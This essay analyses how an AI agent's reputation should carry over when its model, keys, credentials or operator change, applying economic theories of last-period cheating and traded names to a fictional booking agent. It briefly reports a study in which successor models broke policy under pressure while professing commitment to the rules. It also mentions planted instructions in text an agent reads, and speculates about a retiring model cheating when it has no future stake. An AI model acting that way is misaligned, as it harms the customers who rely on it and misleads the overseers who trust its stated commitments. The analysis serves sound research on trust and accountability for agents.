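# Carrying reputation across model versions, key rotation and credential expiry in AI agents

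## What an agent's record attaches to, and why the last period matters

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that uses tools, accounts or money to act for someone. People and other programs decide whether to deal with an agent partly by its record, the stored evidence of its past conduct, such as ratings, completed jobs and incidents. A record is usually attached to a name or an identifier, but the things behind it do not last. AI companies retire models, security staff replace cryptographic keys, certificates expire and businesses change hands. Someone then has to decide whether the successor may use the old record. Economists have studied a version of this problem for decades, using shops and brand names as examples, while research on identity for software agents is much newer.

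ParcelDesk, a fictional agent used here as an example, books deliveries for small shops. A shop sends it the size of a parcel, a destination and some money, and ParcelDesk chooses a courier, books the collection and pays. It has several thousand completed bookings and good ratings. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it, and its developer is the company that trained the model inside it.

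### Keys, credentials and registries

Software can prove who it is with a digital signature. Its owner first generates two matching keys, which are long strings of bits, then keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to everyone. A fixed calculation on a message and the private key produces the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the matching private key made the signature, but cannot use the public key to make one. The US federal standard, *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023), gives signatures two main uses, detecting unauthorised changes to data and authenticating the signer. A shop that receives a signed booking confirmation can therefore check that someone with ParcelDesk's private key signed it. The signature does not show which model wrote the message, or whether the same person or organisation still holds the key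 as last year.

A credential is a signed statement by an issuer about a subject. For example, a couriers' association might sign a statement that ParcelDesk is insured until 30 June. In the verifiable credentials scheme from W3C, the web standards body, the statement can include its own period of validity. The shop checks the association's signature and reads the date.

A registry is a shared directory that lists agents, their identifiers and sometimes their records. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes ERC-8004, a prominent registry proposed in August 2025 for agents on the Ethereum blockchain. Its identity registry gives each agent a token and records the blockchain address that controls it, its reputation registry holds customers' feedback, and its validation registry holds further proofs about the agent. In the paper's terms, this gives an agent a protocol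 identity but not an economic identity, which would link it to a person or firm that would bear the consequences of misconduct.

### What can change beneath one name

Five things can change while ParcelDesk goes on being ParcelDesk.

| What changes | Who decides | What a shop can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer ends it; the operator, or a hosting company, picks the replacement | Usually nothing, unless the operator announces it |
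| Prompt and tools | The operator | Usually nothing |
| Signing key | Whoever holds the current private key | A new public key, if the shop checks signatures |
| Credential | The issuer | The contents and the end date |
| Operator | The seller and the buyer | Perhaps a new controlling address in a registry |

Developers announce a model's retirement well in advance. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* publicly lists the dates for Claude models, and the company gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released ones. On 23 November 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its generally available models, and its model list can include a shutdown date that software can look up.

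The switch itself can be much less visible. A host can redirect calls from a retired model to a newer one. Under Databricks' *AI models maintenance policy*, for example, calls to Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 19 November 2026. Some names are meant to point to different models over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* entry for 7 October 2026 says the company updated the model behind the name "chat-latest" and will keep doing so. An operator who had built ParcelDesk on such a name would get a new model without changing anything, and the shops would not know. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) calls this the "it got worse overnight" failure and argues that no current protocol can detect it.

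The prompt (the model's standing instructions) and the tools (the programs it may call) are even easier to change. Since 30 October 2026, OpenAI has let customers replace an agent's entire tool list mid-session. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) classes the prompt, persona, tools and credentials as changeable, and finds that none of them is tied to one entity as a fingerprint is to a body. Outsiders can interfere here too, by planting instructions in text the agent reads.

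Anyone who checks can see that an agent's key has changed. The agent can still keep its name, because, as *SoulAuth* (2026) points out, W3C's decentralized identifiers let the key change while the identifier stays the same. The protocols determine how to prove that the new key succeeds the old one. A change of operator is harder to spot. The registry shows the change if ParcelDesk's buyer takes control from a new blockchain address, but not if the seller simply hands over the private key.

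According to *Governable Individuals* (2026), the weakness of registered agent names is that "the name outlives the substrate it named". When one identity ends and another takes over its record, the first is the predecessor and the second is the successor. The lineage is the recorded chain of these handovers, and the lineage controller is whoever can choose the successor. Inheritance is any rule or practice by which others judge the successor on the predecessor's record.

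### The last-period problem

Suppose ParcelDesk earns 10 in each period of honest work. In any period it could instead keep the shops' money and book nothing. It would gain 60 once, but this would destroy its record and nobody would hire it again. A payment one period later is worth 0.9 of the same payment now. The operator weighs these payoffs, because it keeps the earnings and controls the agent's conduct.

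Honest business from the next period onward is worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 and so on, which adds up to 90. Cheating now yields 60, which is 50 more than the 10 from honest work. By cheating, ParcelDesk would give up 90 to gain 50, so it stays honest. *The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral, 2005) derives the general condition that honesty can hold if the discount factor, here 0.9, exceeds the cost of honest work as a share of the price, here 50/60, or about 0.83.

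That margin is fairly narrow. The calculation assumes that shops always notice cheating; if they noticed only half the time, the expected loss would be 45 and cheating would pay. It also assumes that every period is alike. A single job on which cheating brought in more than 100, while honest work still earned 10, would make cheating profitable. Gatta and colleagues think this matters for agents in particular, because a better record attracts more business and so increases what an agent could gain by cheating.

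Suppose everyone learns that ParcelDesk will close after period 20. In period 20 the operator would cheat, because it would gain 50 and have no future business to lose. This is the last-period problem, in which reputation no longer restrains an actor that knows it has no future business at stake. But shops can foresee the cheating, so none hires ParcelDesk in period 20. Period 19 then becomes the last period with any business, so the operator would cheat then, and shops foresee that too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to period 1. Economists call this backward induction. Cabral's result is that with any known, finite number of rounds, the seller never makes an effort and buyers never pay for one.

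The full collapse happens only if customers look ahead. If the shops kept trusting ParcelDesk to the end, the operator would do better to wait until period 20 to cheat, since one more honest period followed by cheating is worth 10 + 0.9 × 60 = 64, against 60 for cheating at once. The collapse also requires customers to be certain what kind of seller they face. Cabral shows that if buyers think a seller might be the kind that always delivers, an ordinary seller will work in the early periods to pass for one, and stop only in the last. Behaviour in experiments seems closer to these cases, where cheating comes late. *SODE* (2026), a study of cooperation among AI agents, cites experiments on finitely repeated games in which cooperation often breaks down near the end.

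An unknown end date does far less harm than a known one. Suppose ParcelDesk's business has a fixed chance of stopping for good after each period. The value of its future business falls as that chance rises, but stays above 50 as long as the chance is below about 7 per cent per period. A published retirement date matters because it turns an uncertain end into a known last period, at least for the model. The date may not mark an end for an operator who plans to load another model and continue under the same name.

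### Whitewashing and the price of a new name

The calculation so far also assumes that an operator cannot replace a destroyed record with a fresh one. If registering a new name is free, an operator can take the 60, drop ParcelDesk and return next week under another name, which is called whitewashing. Once customers know this is possible, they have no reason to trust a new name, and Cabral shows that honest trade then cannot start unless a new name costs something. With the running numbers, it has to cost at least 55.6 (which counts for 50 when paid one period later), more than five periods of honest earnings. Honest newcomers have to pay this too.

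In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked whether a cleverer arrangement could avoid penalizing the innocent. In the 1999 version, they model a large population whose members meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If one cheats a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, both get nothing. In each period, a fraction α of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can see the full history of every name, and anyone can take a new name for free.

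When names are permanent, the average payoff comes close to the maximum of 1 if everyone punishes whoever cheated in the previous round. When players can change names freely, a cheater can escape that punishment by taking a new name. If everyone instead stopped cooperating after a single act of cheating, one mistake or one vandal would end cooperation for the whole population, and in a large population somebody slips in nearly every period. Cooperation can survive under a convention in which newcomers cooperate even though established players sometimes cheat them. The average payoff then falls to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of the population replaced each period. With α = 0.1, the payoff is about 0.95, and established players cheat newcomers a little under 60% of the time.

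Friedman and Resnick then prove that no equilibrium does significantly better when the population is large, mistakes are rare and turnover is below 30 per cent. An established name must be worth enough more than a new one that nobody wants to cheat and start again under a new one. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to move value from newcomers to established players. Even a 5 per cent loss falls entirely on newcomers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

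An entry fee can remove the loss in principle, but in practice a fee high enough to deter rich cheats keeps out poor but honest players. Friedman and Resnick favour an intermediary that issues each person one pseudonym per marketplace, using cryptography that prevents even the intermediary from telling whose it is. This requires a reliable way to count people, and it is less clear what to count with agents, since an operator can create thousands of them.

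Newcomers suffer for a second reason, unrelated to deterrence. If sellers who fail drop their names, they reappear among the newcomers and lower the average quality of that group. For example, suppose half of all sellers are good and succeed nine times in ten, while the rest succeed five times in ten. Under Cabral's formula for sellers who live for two periods, the chance that a newcomer is good is 50 per cent when names are permanent but 42 per cent when renaming is free.

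### Three questions about a successor

A successor with a verified link to its predecessor can avoid these problems because its past is known. The link's value depends on which of three questions it can be used to answer.

One question is whether this agent is the authorised successor. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, ask "If the model is replaced, did the agent migrate or die?" They answer that it migrated if its identity, memory and code carry over along a traceable lineage and someone with the right to approve the move did so. The model, the host computer and the software that connects them are replaceable. A stable name isn't enough to identify the successor, because anyone who copies ParcelDesk's files to a second server gets a second ParcelDesk with the same identifier. Signatures and registries work well for questions of this kind.

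Another question is whether the old record predicts how the successor will behave. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, loaded the same persona, memories and rules onto three different models and pressed each to break a policy. Compliance differed by 3.3 and 2.5 percentage points in two of the three pairings, and by a negligible 0.7 in the third. Every model had professed strong commitment to the rules in every run. The gaps are small and come from one benchmark, but they show that an authorised successor with its files intact may still behave differently, and that asking it about its commitment to the rules will not reveal this.

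The last question is about discipline, or whether the prospect of inheritance kept the predecessor honest. Economists have long separated this from prediction. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) uses the example of a chef. Diners may be unsure of the chef's talent, which past meals gradually reveal, or of whether the chef is buying fresh ingredients or cheap ones, a choice that the fear of losing customers can influence. Cabral reserves "reputation" for the belief that someone is of a certain kind, and "trust" for the expectation that they will do a certain thing.

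For ParcelDesk the answers can easily differ. If a thief copies the whole system, the copy is an unauthorised successor that behaves much like the original. If the operator swaps in a new model, the successor is authorised, but the old ratings may be a poor guide to its behaviour. Even so, wanting to keep those ratings may have kept the operator honest until the swap. Discipline depends on whether the person who controls the predecessor expects to gain from the successor's earnings. If ParcelDesk closes after period 20 and its operator owns the successor that inherits the record, the 90 is still at stake in period 20. If the record passes to a stranger for nothing, the operator has nothing to lose, even if the handover is validly signed. If the operator sells the name, the amount at stake is somewhere between the two, depending on the price.

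## Theory: how a saleable name can discipline its last owner

An operator about to retire has no future business to lose, but it may still own a name it can sell. The economist David Kreps built a theory of the firm on this point. According to Itoh (2016), in *A Retrospective*, Kreps first presented it at a conference in Japan in July 1984, and it was published in Japanese in 1986 and in English in 1990. Kreps wanted to explain why employees trust an employer when no contract can cover every situation in advance. He proposed that a firm can be an intangible name, whose reputation a series of short-lived owners will protect if each has a stake in it.

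### Buying a name, keeping it clean and selling it on

*Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (Kreps, 1990) starts from a game between a customer and a seller. The customer first decides whether to trust the seller. If trusted, the seller can honour that trust, which gives each of them 1, or abuse it, which gives the seller 2 and the customer −1. Without trust, both get 0. In a single round the seller would abuse the trust, so the customer stays away. Repeating the game forever can restore trust, as it did for ParcelDesk.

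Kreps then lets each seller play only one round. A seller buys a name at the start for a price p, and sells it at the end for the same price if nobody has ever abused a customer under it. Otherwise, no one will buy it. An honest owner earns −p + 1 + p = 1, and an abusive owner earns 2 − p. Honesty therefore pays when p is above 1, even though each seller plays only once.

The price an owner can get for the name later gives them a reason to behave well. The price they paid for it is the same however they behave, so an owner who got the name for free has as much reason to look after it as one who bought it, provided that somebody will buy it later. Bar-Isaac (2004), in *Reputation and Professional Services*, compares buying the name to posting a bond that only a well-behaved owner gets back.

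Suppose that ParcelDesk's operator will retire after period 20, that everyone knows this, and that a clean ParcelDesk name sells for 100 at the start of period 21. In period 20, that future 100 is worth 90, so honest work brings 10 + 90 = 100. Cheating brings 60 and leaves a name that nobody will buy. Shops that understand this will hire ParcelDesk in period 20, so the backward induction that destroyed its business in periods 19, 18 and so on does not begin.

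The name is worth 100 to a buyer who expects to earn 10 in every period, starting immediately, because 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on adds up to 100. At that price the retiring operator has 90 at stake, the same as an owner who never retires. A lower price would also keep the operator honest. Honesty in period 20 is at least as profitable as cheating if 10 + 0.9p is at least 60, where p is the sale price, so the name has to sell for at least 55.6. A new name has to cost the same amount to stop whitewashing, because in both cases a loss one period later has to outweigh an immediate gain of 50.

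A buyer might not pay 55.6 for the old name, because it could register a new one for free and build its own record. Suppose a newcomer earns nothing for its first few periods and then earns as much as ParcelDesk. The old name is then worth only the earnings a buyer would otherwise lose during that wait. Seven periods of earnings are worth 52.2 and eight are worth 57.0, so the prospect of a sale keeps the last owner honest only if newcomers have to wait about eight periods. An old name has a price because newcomers start at a disadvantage, as they do in Friedman and Resnick's marketplace.

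For the sale price to deter cheating, the cheating must also be likely to come to light before the sale. If the operator cheats in period 20 and the shops find out in period 22, the operator keeps both the 60 from cheating and the money for the name, and the buyer has a worthless name. With a price of 100, the operator gains nothing by cheating only if the chance of discovery before the sale is at least 56 per cent. A buyer could hold back part of the price for a few periods to guard against this.

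The arrangement has three well-known weaknesses. First, it depends entirely on expectations. Buyers pay for the name because they expect shops to trust it, and shops trust it because they expect its owner to want the next buyer's money. If shops came to believe that every owner cheats, they would hire nobody, the name would be worthless and their belief would be correct. Kreps's game has equilibria both with and without this trust. Second, the name is worth no more after a hundred honest rounds than after one. Third, when an owner cheats, the 100 disappears, and none of it goes to the shops that lost their money.

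The arrangement also fails if everyone knows when the business will end. Suppose everyone knows that a new delivery system will make ParcelDesk useless after period 30. Whoever owns the name in period 30 will cheat, because they cannot sell it afterwards. Nobody will buy it for that period, and by backward induction every earlier sale fails too. Kreps's model therefore requires a chain of owners with no known last member.

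### Names that sell even when the end is known

In *What's in a Name?*, Tadelis (1999) assumes that sellers differ in ability and cannot change it, and that customers see a name's record but not when the name changes owner. Under these conditions an active market in names always exists, whether the economy goes on forever or stops on a known date.

This example uses the success rates given earlier for newcomers. Half of all sellers are good and succeed nine times in ten, and the rest succeed five times in ten. Each seller works for two periods, and a new generation starts as an old one retires. The economy ends after period 2.

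In period 1, 70 per cent of sellers succeed. Those who fail drop their names, and those who succeed and retire sell theirs to new sellers. Assume that good and bad new sellers are equally likely to buy. In period 2, half the sellers with a successful name earned it, and 64 per cent of those are good. The other half bought it, and 50 per cent of those are good. A customer who cannot tell whether a name was earned or bought puts the chance that its owner is good at 57 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for a seller with a blank name.

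The customer therefore expects a seller with a successful name to succeed about 73 per cent of the time, and a seller with a blank name about 63 per cent. If a success is worth 10 to a customer and customers bid against each other, the successful name lets its owner charge 0.95 more, so somebody will pay up to 0.95 for it even though there is no period 3.

The buyer of a name profits because customers cannot distinguish it from a seller who earned the record. This requires that some owners did earn their records. If every name were sold after every period, a record would be no evidence of its current owner's ability, and nobody would pay for the name. Tadelis (2001), in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, adds that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, unlike in Kreps's game.

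Tadelis shows that there is no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy good names, so a purchase does not prove that the buyer is good. If only good sellers bought them, customers would pay a high premium to sellers with such names. Bad sellers would then want one even more than good sellers do, because they are less likely to earn a good record themselves. In the example above, the owner of a blank name is also less likely to be good than without trade, when the chance was 42 per cent.

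### Why a retiring owner works as hard as a young one

Sellers in the 1999 theory make no choices about their work, so the sale of names cannot make anyone more honest. *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2002) lets some sellers choose their effort. Good sellers succeed with probability P. Opportunistic sellers succeed with probability eP, where e is the effort they choose, from 0 to 1, and more effort costs them more. Customers pay in advance, cannot make the fee depend on the result, and compete until the fee equals the expected value of the work.

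Next period's fee is w(S) under a name with a success and w(N) under a new name. A young opportunist who succeeds this period will charge w(S). If the job fails, the seller switches to a new name at no cost and charges w(N). An extra unit of effort raises the chance of success by P, so it is worth P × (w(S) − w(N)) to the young seller.

A retiring opportunist will charge no fee next period, so without a market for names they would have no reason to make any effort. If names can be sold and this period's job succeeds, a starter will pay the retiree w(S) − w(N) for the name, because that is the extra income it brings. An extra unit of effort is therefore again worth P × (w(S) − w(N)). Young and old opportunists face the same benefit and the same cost, so they choose the same effort, which is why Tadelis calls incentives "ageless" when there is a market for reputations.

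Some names are sold in every equilibrium of this economy. Sellers with successful names retire all the time, so there is always a supply. Suppose nobody buys them. A successful name must then earn no more than a new one, so opportunists have no reason to work and only good sellers succeed. But a successful name would then prove that its owner was good, and customers would pay that owner more. New sellers would therefore want to buy successful names, which contradicts the assumption.

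Trade also changes what a record is worth, because opportunists now own some of the successful names. Suppose half the sellers are good and P is 0.8. If opportunists made no effort, a successful name would earn 0.50 more than a new one without trade, and 0.33 more with trade if good and opportunistic starters are equally likely to buy names. Trade therefore gives young sellers less reason to work, but gives old sellers a reason they lacked. In Tadelis's set-up, trade narrows the gap in earnings whenever P is less than 2/(3 × the share of good sellers), which is always true when half the sellers are good. If nine in ten are good, trade widens the gap when P is above 0.74.

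Selling names removes the last-period problem from each owner's career, but not from the market. If the whole economy stops on a known date, a name still has a price in the final period, for the reason given in the 1999 theory, but opportunists make no effort then because nobody will buy from them afterwards.

The results also depend on customers not seeing the sale. In the working-paper version of *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, Tadelis notes that the market can collapse if changes of ownership become public, and that some of the incentives then disappear. Customers who see a sale can ignore the old record and treat the buyer as a newcomer, which leaves the last owner with nothing to sell. The published version adds that this can leave society as a whole worse off.

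Kreps's model works even if customers see the name change hands, because they judge the name whoever owns it, but it requires a chain of owners with no known end. Tadelis's model doesn't require an endless chain, but changes of owner must be hidden from customers. If an agent's lineage shows every change of owner, customers can better judge the new owner, but the old owner may lose the reward for good behavior.

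Other economists are less optimistic about trade in names. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, find that it only postpones the return on good performance until the seller retires. Filipovich (2000) describes economies in which such trade fails to improve conduct or even worsens it.

### Rewards inside an organisation

Many organisations discipline their departing members without selling anything to outsiders. *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (Crémer, 1986) shows that people with limited careers cooperate more when they belong to an organisation that outlasts them, even if they never pay each other. Juniors work because, if one shirks, the next junior will refuse to work when the shirker is senior.

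Suppose a junior and a senior partner share all income equally, and a partner's work costs that partner 8 and brings in 12, or 6 for each. A junior who works loses 2 now but gains 6 a period later, as the senior, when the next junior works. That is a net gain of 4 if the delay doesn't matter. A junior who shirks gets nothing in either period. The senior never works, because working would cost 8 and bring the senior only 6.

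The juniors in this partnership behave well, but the seniors are still undisciplined in their last period. Customers who know this can accept it if the juniors do enough of the work. Crémer finds that it can be optimal to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. Dickson and Shepsle, in *Working and Shirking*, call an arrangement in which members contribute up to a certain age and then stop a "seniority equilibrium". Real people may not find such equilibria easily. In the laboratory study *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001), the subjects failed to use the overlap between generations.

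An organisation can also reward its departing members directly, as a political party might. A politician in a final term will not face another election and could abandon the promises that won the seat. But the party has more elections to come, and its younger members need voters to believe its promises, so they have a reason to reward a departing colleague who keeps them. Unlike the seniors in the partnership above, the departing politician would be rewarded for behaving well at the very end.

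Bar-Isaac (2004), in *Something to Prove*, brings back the sale but keeps it within the firm. Each person works for two periods and then retires on the proceeds. By the second period a successful worker has proved her ability, so her record can't improve, and working alone she would make no effort. Instead she hires a junior whose ability nobody knows and promises at the outset to sell the junior the firm for a price P.

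Customers see how many of the pair's two jobs succeeded, but not which partner did which job. Two successes prove that the junior is able. The junior will pay P only in that case, because otherwise the firm's record is not worth having. If the senior slacks, at most one job succeeds. Customers cannot tell whose it was, so the junior leaves to start again elsewhere. The senior's effort is therefore worthwhile if P, multiplied by the chance that the junior is able, is at least the cost of the effort.

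The same discount for uncertainty applies to ParcelDesk. If the sale for 100 goes through only when a junior partner turns out to be able, and that happens half the time, the prospect of selling is worth 45 in period 20. The operator would gain 50 by cheating, so the chance of a sale would have to be at least 56 per cent to keep the operator honest.

Bar-Isaac's result requires that the junior cannot take the record elsewhere without paying, and that the senior sticks to the agreed price. It also requires that customers cannot tell the two partners' work apart. If they could, an able junior would be valuable whatever the senior did, and the senior would have no reason to make an effort. Tadelis's result depends instead on customers not knowing who owned the name in the past. Bar-Isaac's model, like Kreps's, always has another equilibrium in which customers expect no effort, pay nothing and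 get no effort.

### Which parts of this an AI agent has

In all these theories, one generation ends, its name continues, and someone in the next generation wants the name. In most of them, that person pays for it. How well the theories fit an AI agent depends on what is ending. The table compares an operator who sells ParcelDesk with one who keeps it and replaces the AI model inside.

| In the theories | The operator sells ParcelDesk | The operator replaces the AI model |
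|---|---|---|
| Generation | The operator's time in charge | The AI model's time in service |
| Name | ParcelDesk's identifier and record | The same |
| Buyer | Another operator | Nobody, since the operator keeps the name |
| Price | Goes to the outgoing operator | None, and the outgoing AI model receives nothing |

The sale of ParcelDesk closely matches Kreps and Tadelis, because the outgoing operator both controls the agent's conduct and receives the price. Replacing a key or renewing a credential is even simpler, because the operator stays the same and its 90 is at stake without a sale.

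The theories fit less well when the person who controls the agent does not own it. Suppose a company owns ParcelDesk, and a departing engineer still holds the private key and can edit the prompt. If the engineer misused ParcelDesk in the last week, the company would lose 100 and the engineer would lose none of it. For the theories to apply, whoever makes the choice must have a stake in the price, perhaps through a bonus that the company pays some months after the engineer leaves.

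The operator's 90 also stays at stake when only the AI model changes, so the operator has good reason to test the outgoing model, monitor it and limit its tools until the end. The developer is in a similar position if it hopes to sell the successor to the same customers. The AI model itself has neither stake. If its conduct does not depend on its own prospects, this doesn't matter, because it will behave in its last week as it did in its first. If its conduct does depend on them, it lacks the payment that makes a retiring owner behave.

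Adding the payment also seems hard. Sellers in Bar-Isaac's theory work for two periods and spend their earnings in a third, but a retired AI model has no third period. The closest substitute would be a model that cares how its successor fares, and we would need experiments to find out whether any model does.

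## Theory: when inheritance fails, and who faces the last period instead

In the theories of Kreps and Tadelis, retiring sellers stay honest because they can sell a name with a clean record. This works only if newcomers are better off with that name than with a new one. Filipovich (2002), in *Trading in Names under Moral Hazard*, describes markets where newcomers are better off this way only while some sellers cheat.

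### A price that depends on cheating

In Filipovich's model, sellers work for two periods. Some always deliver good work. The others, the opportunists, are equally capable but can save money by delivering bad work. Customers see a name's record, but not its owner's age or whether the owner bought the name. One bad job proves that the seller is an opportunist. The economy ends on a known date, so there can be no endless chain of owners as in Kreps's theory.

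If every young opportunist delivers good work, every seller has a clean record after one period. Customers then can't use a clean record to tell opportunists from reliable sellers, so no newcomer will pay for one. Retiring opportunists therefore have no record worth selling, and they cheat. Newcomers will pay for a clean record only if some young opportunists cheat, because its owner is then more likely to be reliable than a seller with no record.

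Under those conditions, however, the price is too low. Suppose cheating brings an opportunist 50 today. A young opportunist will cheat only if a clean name would bring in no more than 50 next period, in today's money. A newcomer who buys such a name will use it in that same period, so it is worth at most 50 to them, minus what a blank name would have earned and the small cost of taking part in the market. Newcomers therefore offer the retiring seller less than 50, and the seller prefers to cheat. Filipovich calls this a "catch-22 situation" because old sellers will behave only if some young ones cheat, and the young ones' cheating cancels out the improvement.

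In this market, a clean name raises the earnings of reliable sellers and opportunists by the same amount, so no price attracts one kind and puts off the other. This rules out another possible reason for the name to have a price, which is that its buyers are mostly reliable. Trade in names changes nothing where young opportunists would have built good records anyway, but where some of them already cheat, it can lead more of them to cheat, because bought names make clean records less reliable and lower the fees that sellers with those records earn.

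Tadelis reaches a more hopeful conclusion because his good sellers succeed more often than the rest, so a record is evidence of ability even if nobody cheats. Filipovich considers this the crucial difference. He also concedes that his more extreme results probably depend on his assumptions, including that cheating has no degrees and that customers always recognise it.

Which theory fits an AI agent better depends on the kind of misconduct. ParcelDesk's skill at choosing couriers depends on its model and tools, so its record of prompt deliveries is evidence of ability, as in Tadelis's theory. Any agent can refrain from stealing, so a record of never having stolen is closer to Filipovich's case. A buyer would probably pay for ParcelDesk's name mainly because of the deliveries. The name's sale value can still deter theft, provided that one theft ruins the whole record.

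### Who buys the best names, and who drops the worst

When a good name can be sold, the buyer may not be one that customers would want. *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2000) models a market in which customers see only imperfect evidence of a firm's effort. Competent newcomers are most likely to buy an average reputation and build it up, while inept newcomers prefer either a low reputation or a very high one, which they then run down.

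Filipovich explains that a very good reputation is hard to damage, which makes it useful to a bad owner. Suppose ParcelDesk has 5,000 successful bookings and no failures, and its new owner fails on 20 of the next 100. Its average success rate is still 99.6 per cent. The buyer who pays the most for the old record, and so gives the seller the strongest reason to protect it, may be the one who treats customers worst.

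Trade in names also reduces what a good record earns while its owner is working. *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation* (Marvel and Ye, 2008) models a market where a successful service is worth 1 to a customer and sellers' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without trade, a name with a success earns 2/9 more than a new one. Trade cuts this premium to 1/9, because some of the owners bought their names. The owner gets the other 1/9 by selling the name on retirement.

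The total is the same, but half of it comes a period later. With the discount factor of 0.9 used for ParcelDesk, the delay costs even the best seller only about 1 per cent of lifetime earnings. Fewer sellers enter as a result, which is harmful when entry is expensive and too few good sellers enter, but can be useful when entry is cheap because it discourages weak sellers. Registering an agent is often cheap, which favours trade. However, sellers in this model cannot choose how hard they work, so the model cannot be used to test whether trade prevents last-period cheating.

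Owners of bad names are more likely to abandon them than to sell them. In the model in *Incentives and Reputation when Names can be Replaced* (Vial and Zurita, 2013), a firm can take a new name for free whenever customers think less of it than of a newcomer. The more customers trust newcomers, the less a firm with a given reputation has to gain from effort, because it can escape the consequences of failure by changing its name.

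A firm with a very bad reputation, by contrast, has little reason to try, because customers are so sure it is incompetent that one good job hardly changes their minds. A new name can restore that reason. In one of Vial and Zurita's numerical examples, effort becomes worthwhile at every level of reputation when customers raise their estimate of the chance that a newcomer is competent from 2 to 10 per cent. At 40 per cent, newcomers have so little to prove that firms with reputations below 50 per cent stop making an effort. A rule that permanently attaches every past failure to an agent's successors could therefore leave some of them with no reason to improve.

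### When customers can see the sale

In *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, the market for names depends on customers not noticing when a name is sold. Hakenes and Peitz (2006), in *Observable Reputation Trading*, argue that a good name can keep its price even when everyone sees the sale.

The example is a German doctor who retires and sells the practice. Privately insured patients pay higher fees, leave a bad doctor after one visit and stay with a good one. A bad doctor who buys a good practice therefore earns the higher fees for only one period, while a good doctor earns them until retirement. If the practice's price equals one period's extra fees, a bad doctor gains nothing by buying it, but a good doctor still finds it worthwhile. Patients therefore stay, correctly expecting a good doctor to take over.

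This may not work for an agent that handles money. In the model, the worst a bad doctor can do is collect one period of higher fees. A thief who bought ParcelDesk could take 60 in the first period, so the price would have to be at least 60 to keep thieves away. An honest buyer would pay that much only if starting under a new name meant about nine periods without earnings, since nine periods of earnings are worth 61.3.

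The result also depends on patients knowing only their own doctor. Hakenes and Peitz note that if reputations were public, there could be other equilibria, including one in which patients believe that bad doctors always buy the good practices. An agent registry that publishes ratings makes reputations public, so a visible sale could leave the old record with its full value or with none, depending on what kind of buyer customers expect.

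### A better record gives an agent more to steal

The calculations so far hold the amount ParcelDesk can steal at 60. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, that amount grows with the record. A record consists of an average score and the amount of evidence behind it, and both attract business. An honest agent earns a fee on that business, while a cheating agent takes a larger share of it once, pays the cost of starting again and returns with a poor record.

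The condition is simplest when records change very slowly and there is no deposit. Let v be the amount of business, f the fee as a share of it, θ the share that a cheat can take, C the cost of starting again, W the present value of the business that the cheat can rebuild, and β the discount factor. Cheating then pays if

θv − C + W > fv / (1 − β).

The right-hand side is the value of earning honest fees forever. For ParcelDesk it is 100, while θv is 60, so cheating is profitable only if W exceeds C by more than 40. More business strengthens the incentive to stay honest here, because each doubling adds more to the right-hand side than to the left.

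Suppose instead that ParcelDesk could take 120 by cheating for every 10 it earned honestly, that starting again cost 40 and that it could rebuild nothing. Cheating would bring 80, compared with 100 from honesty. With three times the business, cheating would bring 320 and honesty only 300. This agent would be honest until its good record had doubled its business, and after that it would earn more by cheating.

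A growing record adds to temptation if θ, the share a cheat can take, is larger than f / (1 − β), the value of current and future fees as a share of the business. If θ is smaller, a growing record adds to discipline. In their numerical work, Gatta and colleagues use a fee of 6 per cent and let a cheat take 70 per cent. At a discount factor of 0.9, the fees are worth 60 per cent of the business, so temptation grows with the record. At 0.95 they are worth 120 per cent, so the record strengthens discipline. An inherited record raises v at once, so a successor can steal a great deal on its first day.

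Misconduct also becomes more attractive if part of the record survives it. Gatta and colleagues compare an agent that keeps its name and long history but gets a lower score with one that has to start again. The first agent has more reason to cheat if the value of future business is otherwise the same. The paper's numerical results generally agree when that value can adjust.

Cheating brings ParcelDesk an extra 50 and puts 90 at risk. If more than 44 per cent of its future business survived the cheating, it would lose less than 50, so it would do better to cheat. This could easily happen if a registry averages ratings, since one theft would barely change the average of 5,000 good bookings. Vial and Zurita's case for forgiveness applies to names with almost no business left, but an agent with a valuable record needs a much harsher penalty.

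### Where the last period goes

The person who chooses an agent's conduct may receive only part of the price of its name. Suppose this person will receive a share s of the value of ParcelDesk's name next period, when it will be worth 100, equivalent to 90 now. Cheating in the last period gains 50, so honesty requires 90 × s to be at least 50, or s to be at least 0.56. A departing engineer with a 5 per cent share would gain 50 by cheating and lose 4.5. If the name would sell for only 70 next period, the share would have to be at least 0.79.

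Inheritance makes this share matter for the lineage controller. Suppose an operator is the lineage controller for 100 agents like ParcelDesk and keeps them under one shared record as it replaces their models and keys. Cheating with one agent gains the operator 50 but risks 9,000, so even a 0.6 per cent chance of discovery would deter it. If the agent had its own record, deterrence would require a 56 per cent chance.

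Economists know this effect from umbrella branding, in which a firm sells several products under one name. In Hakenes and Peitz's summary of Wernerfelt's 1988 theory, the firm takes care with a new product to protect the reputation of the old one. *The Incentive Properties of Collective Reputation* finds that a shared reputation can produce better quality than individual ones when customers often fail to notice good work. However, it finds that groups of separate producers break up unless some members pay others, a problem that an operator owning all 100 agents does not have.

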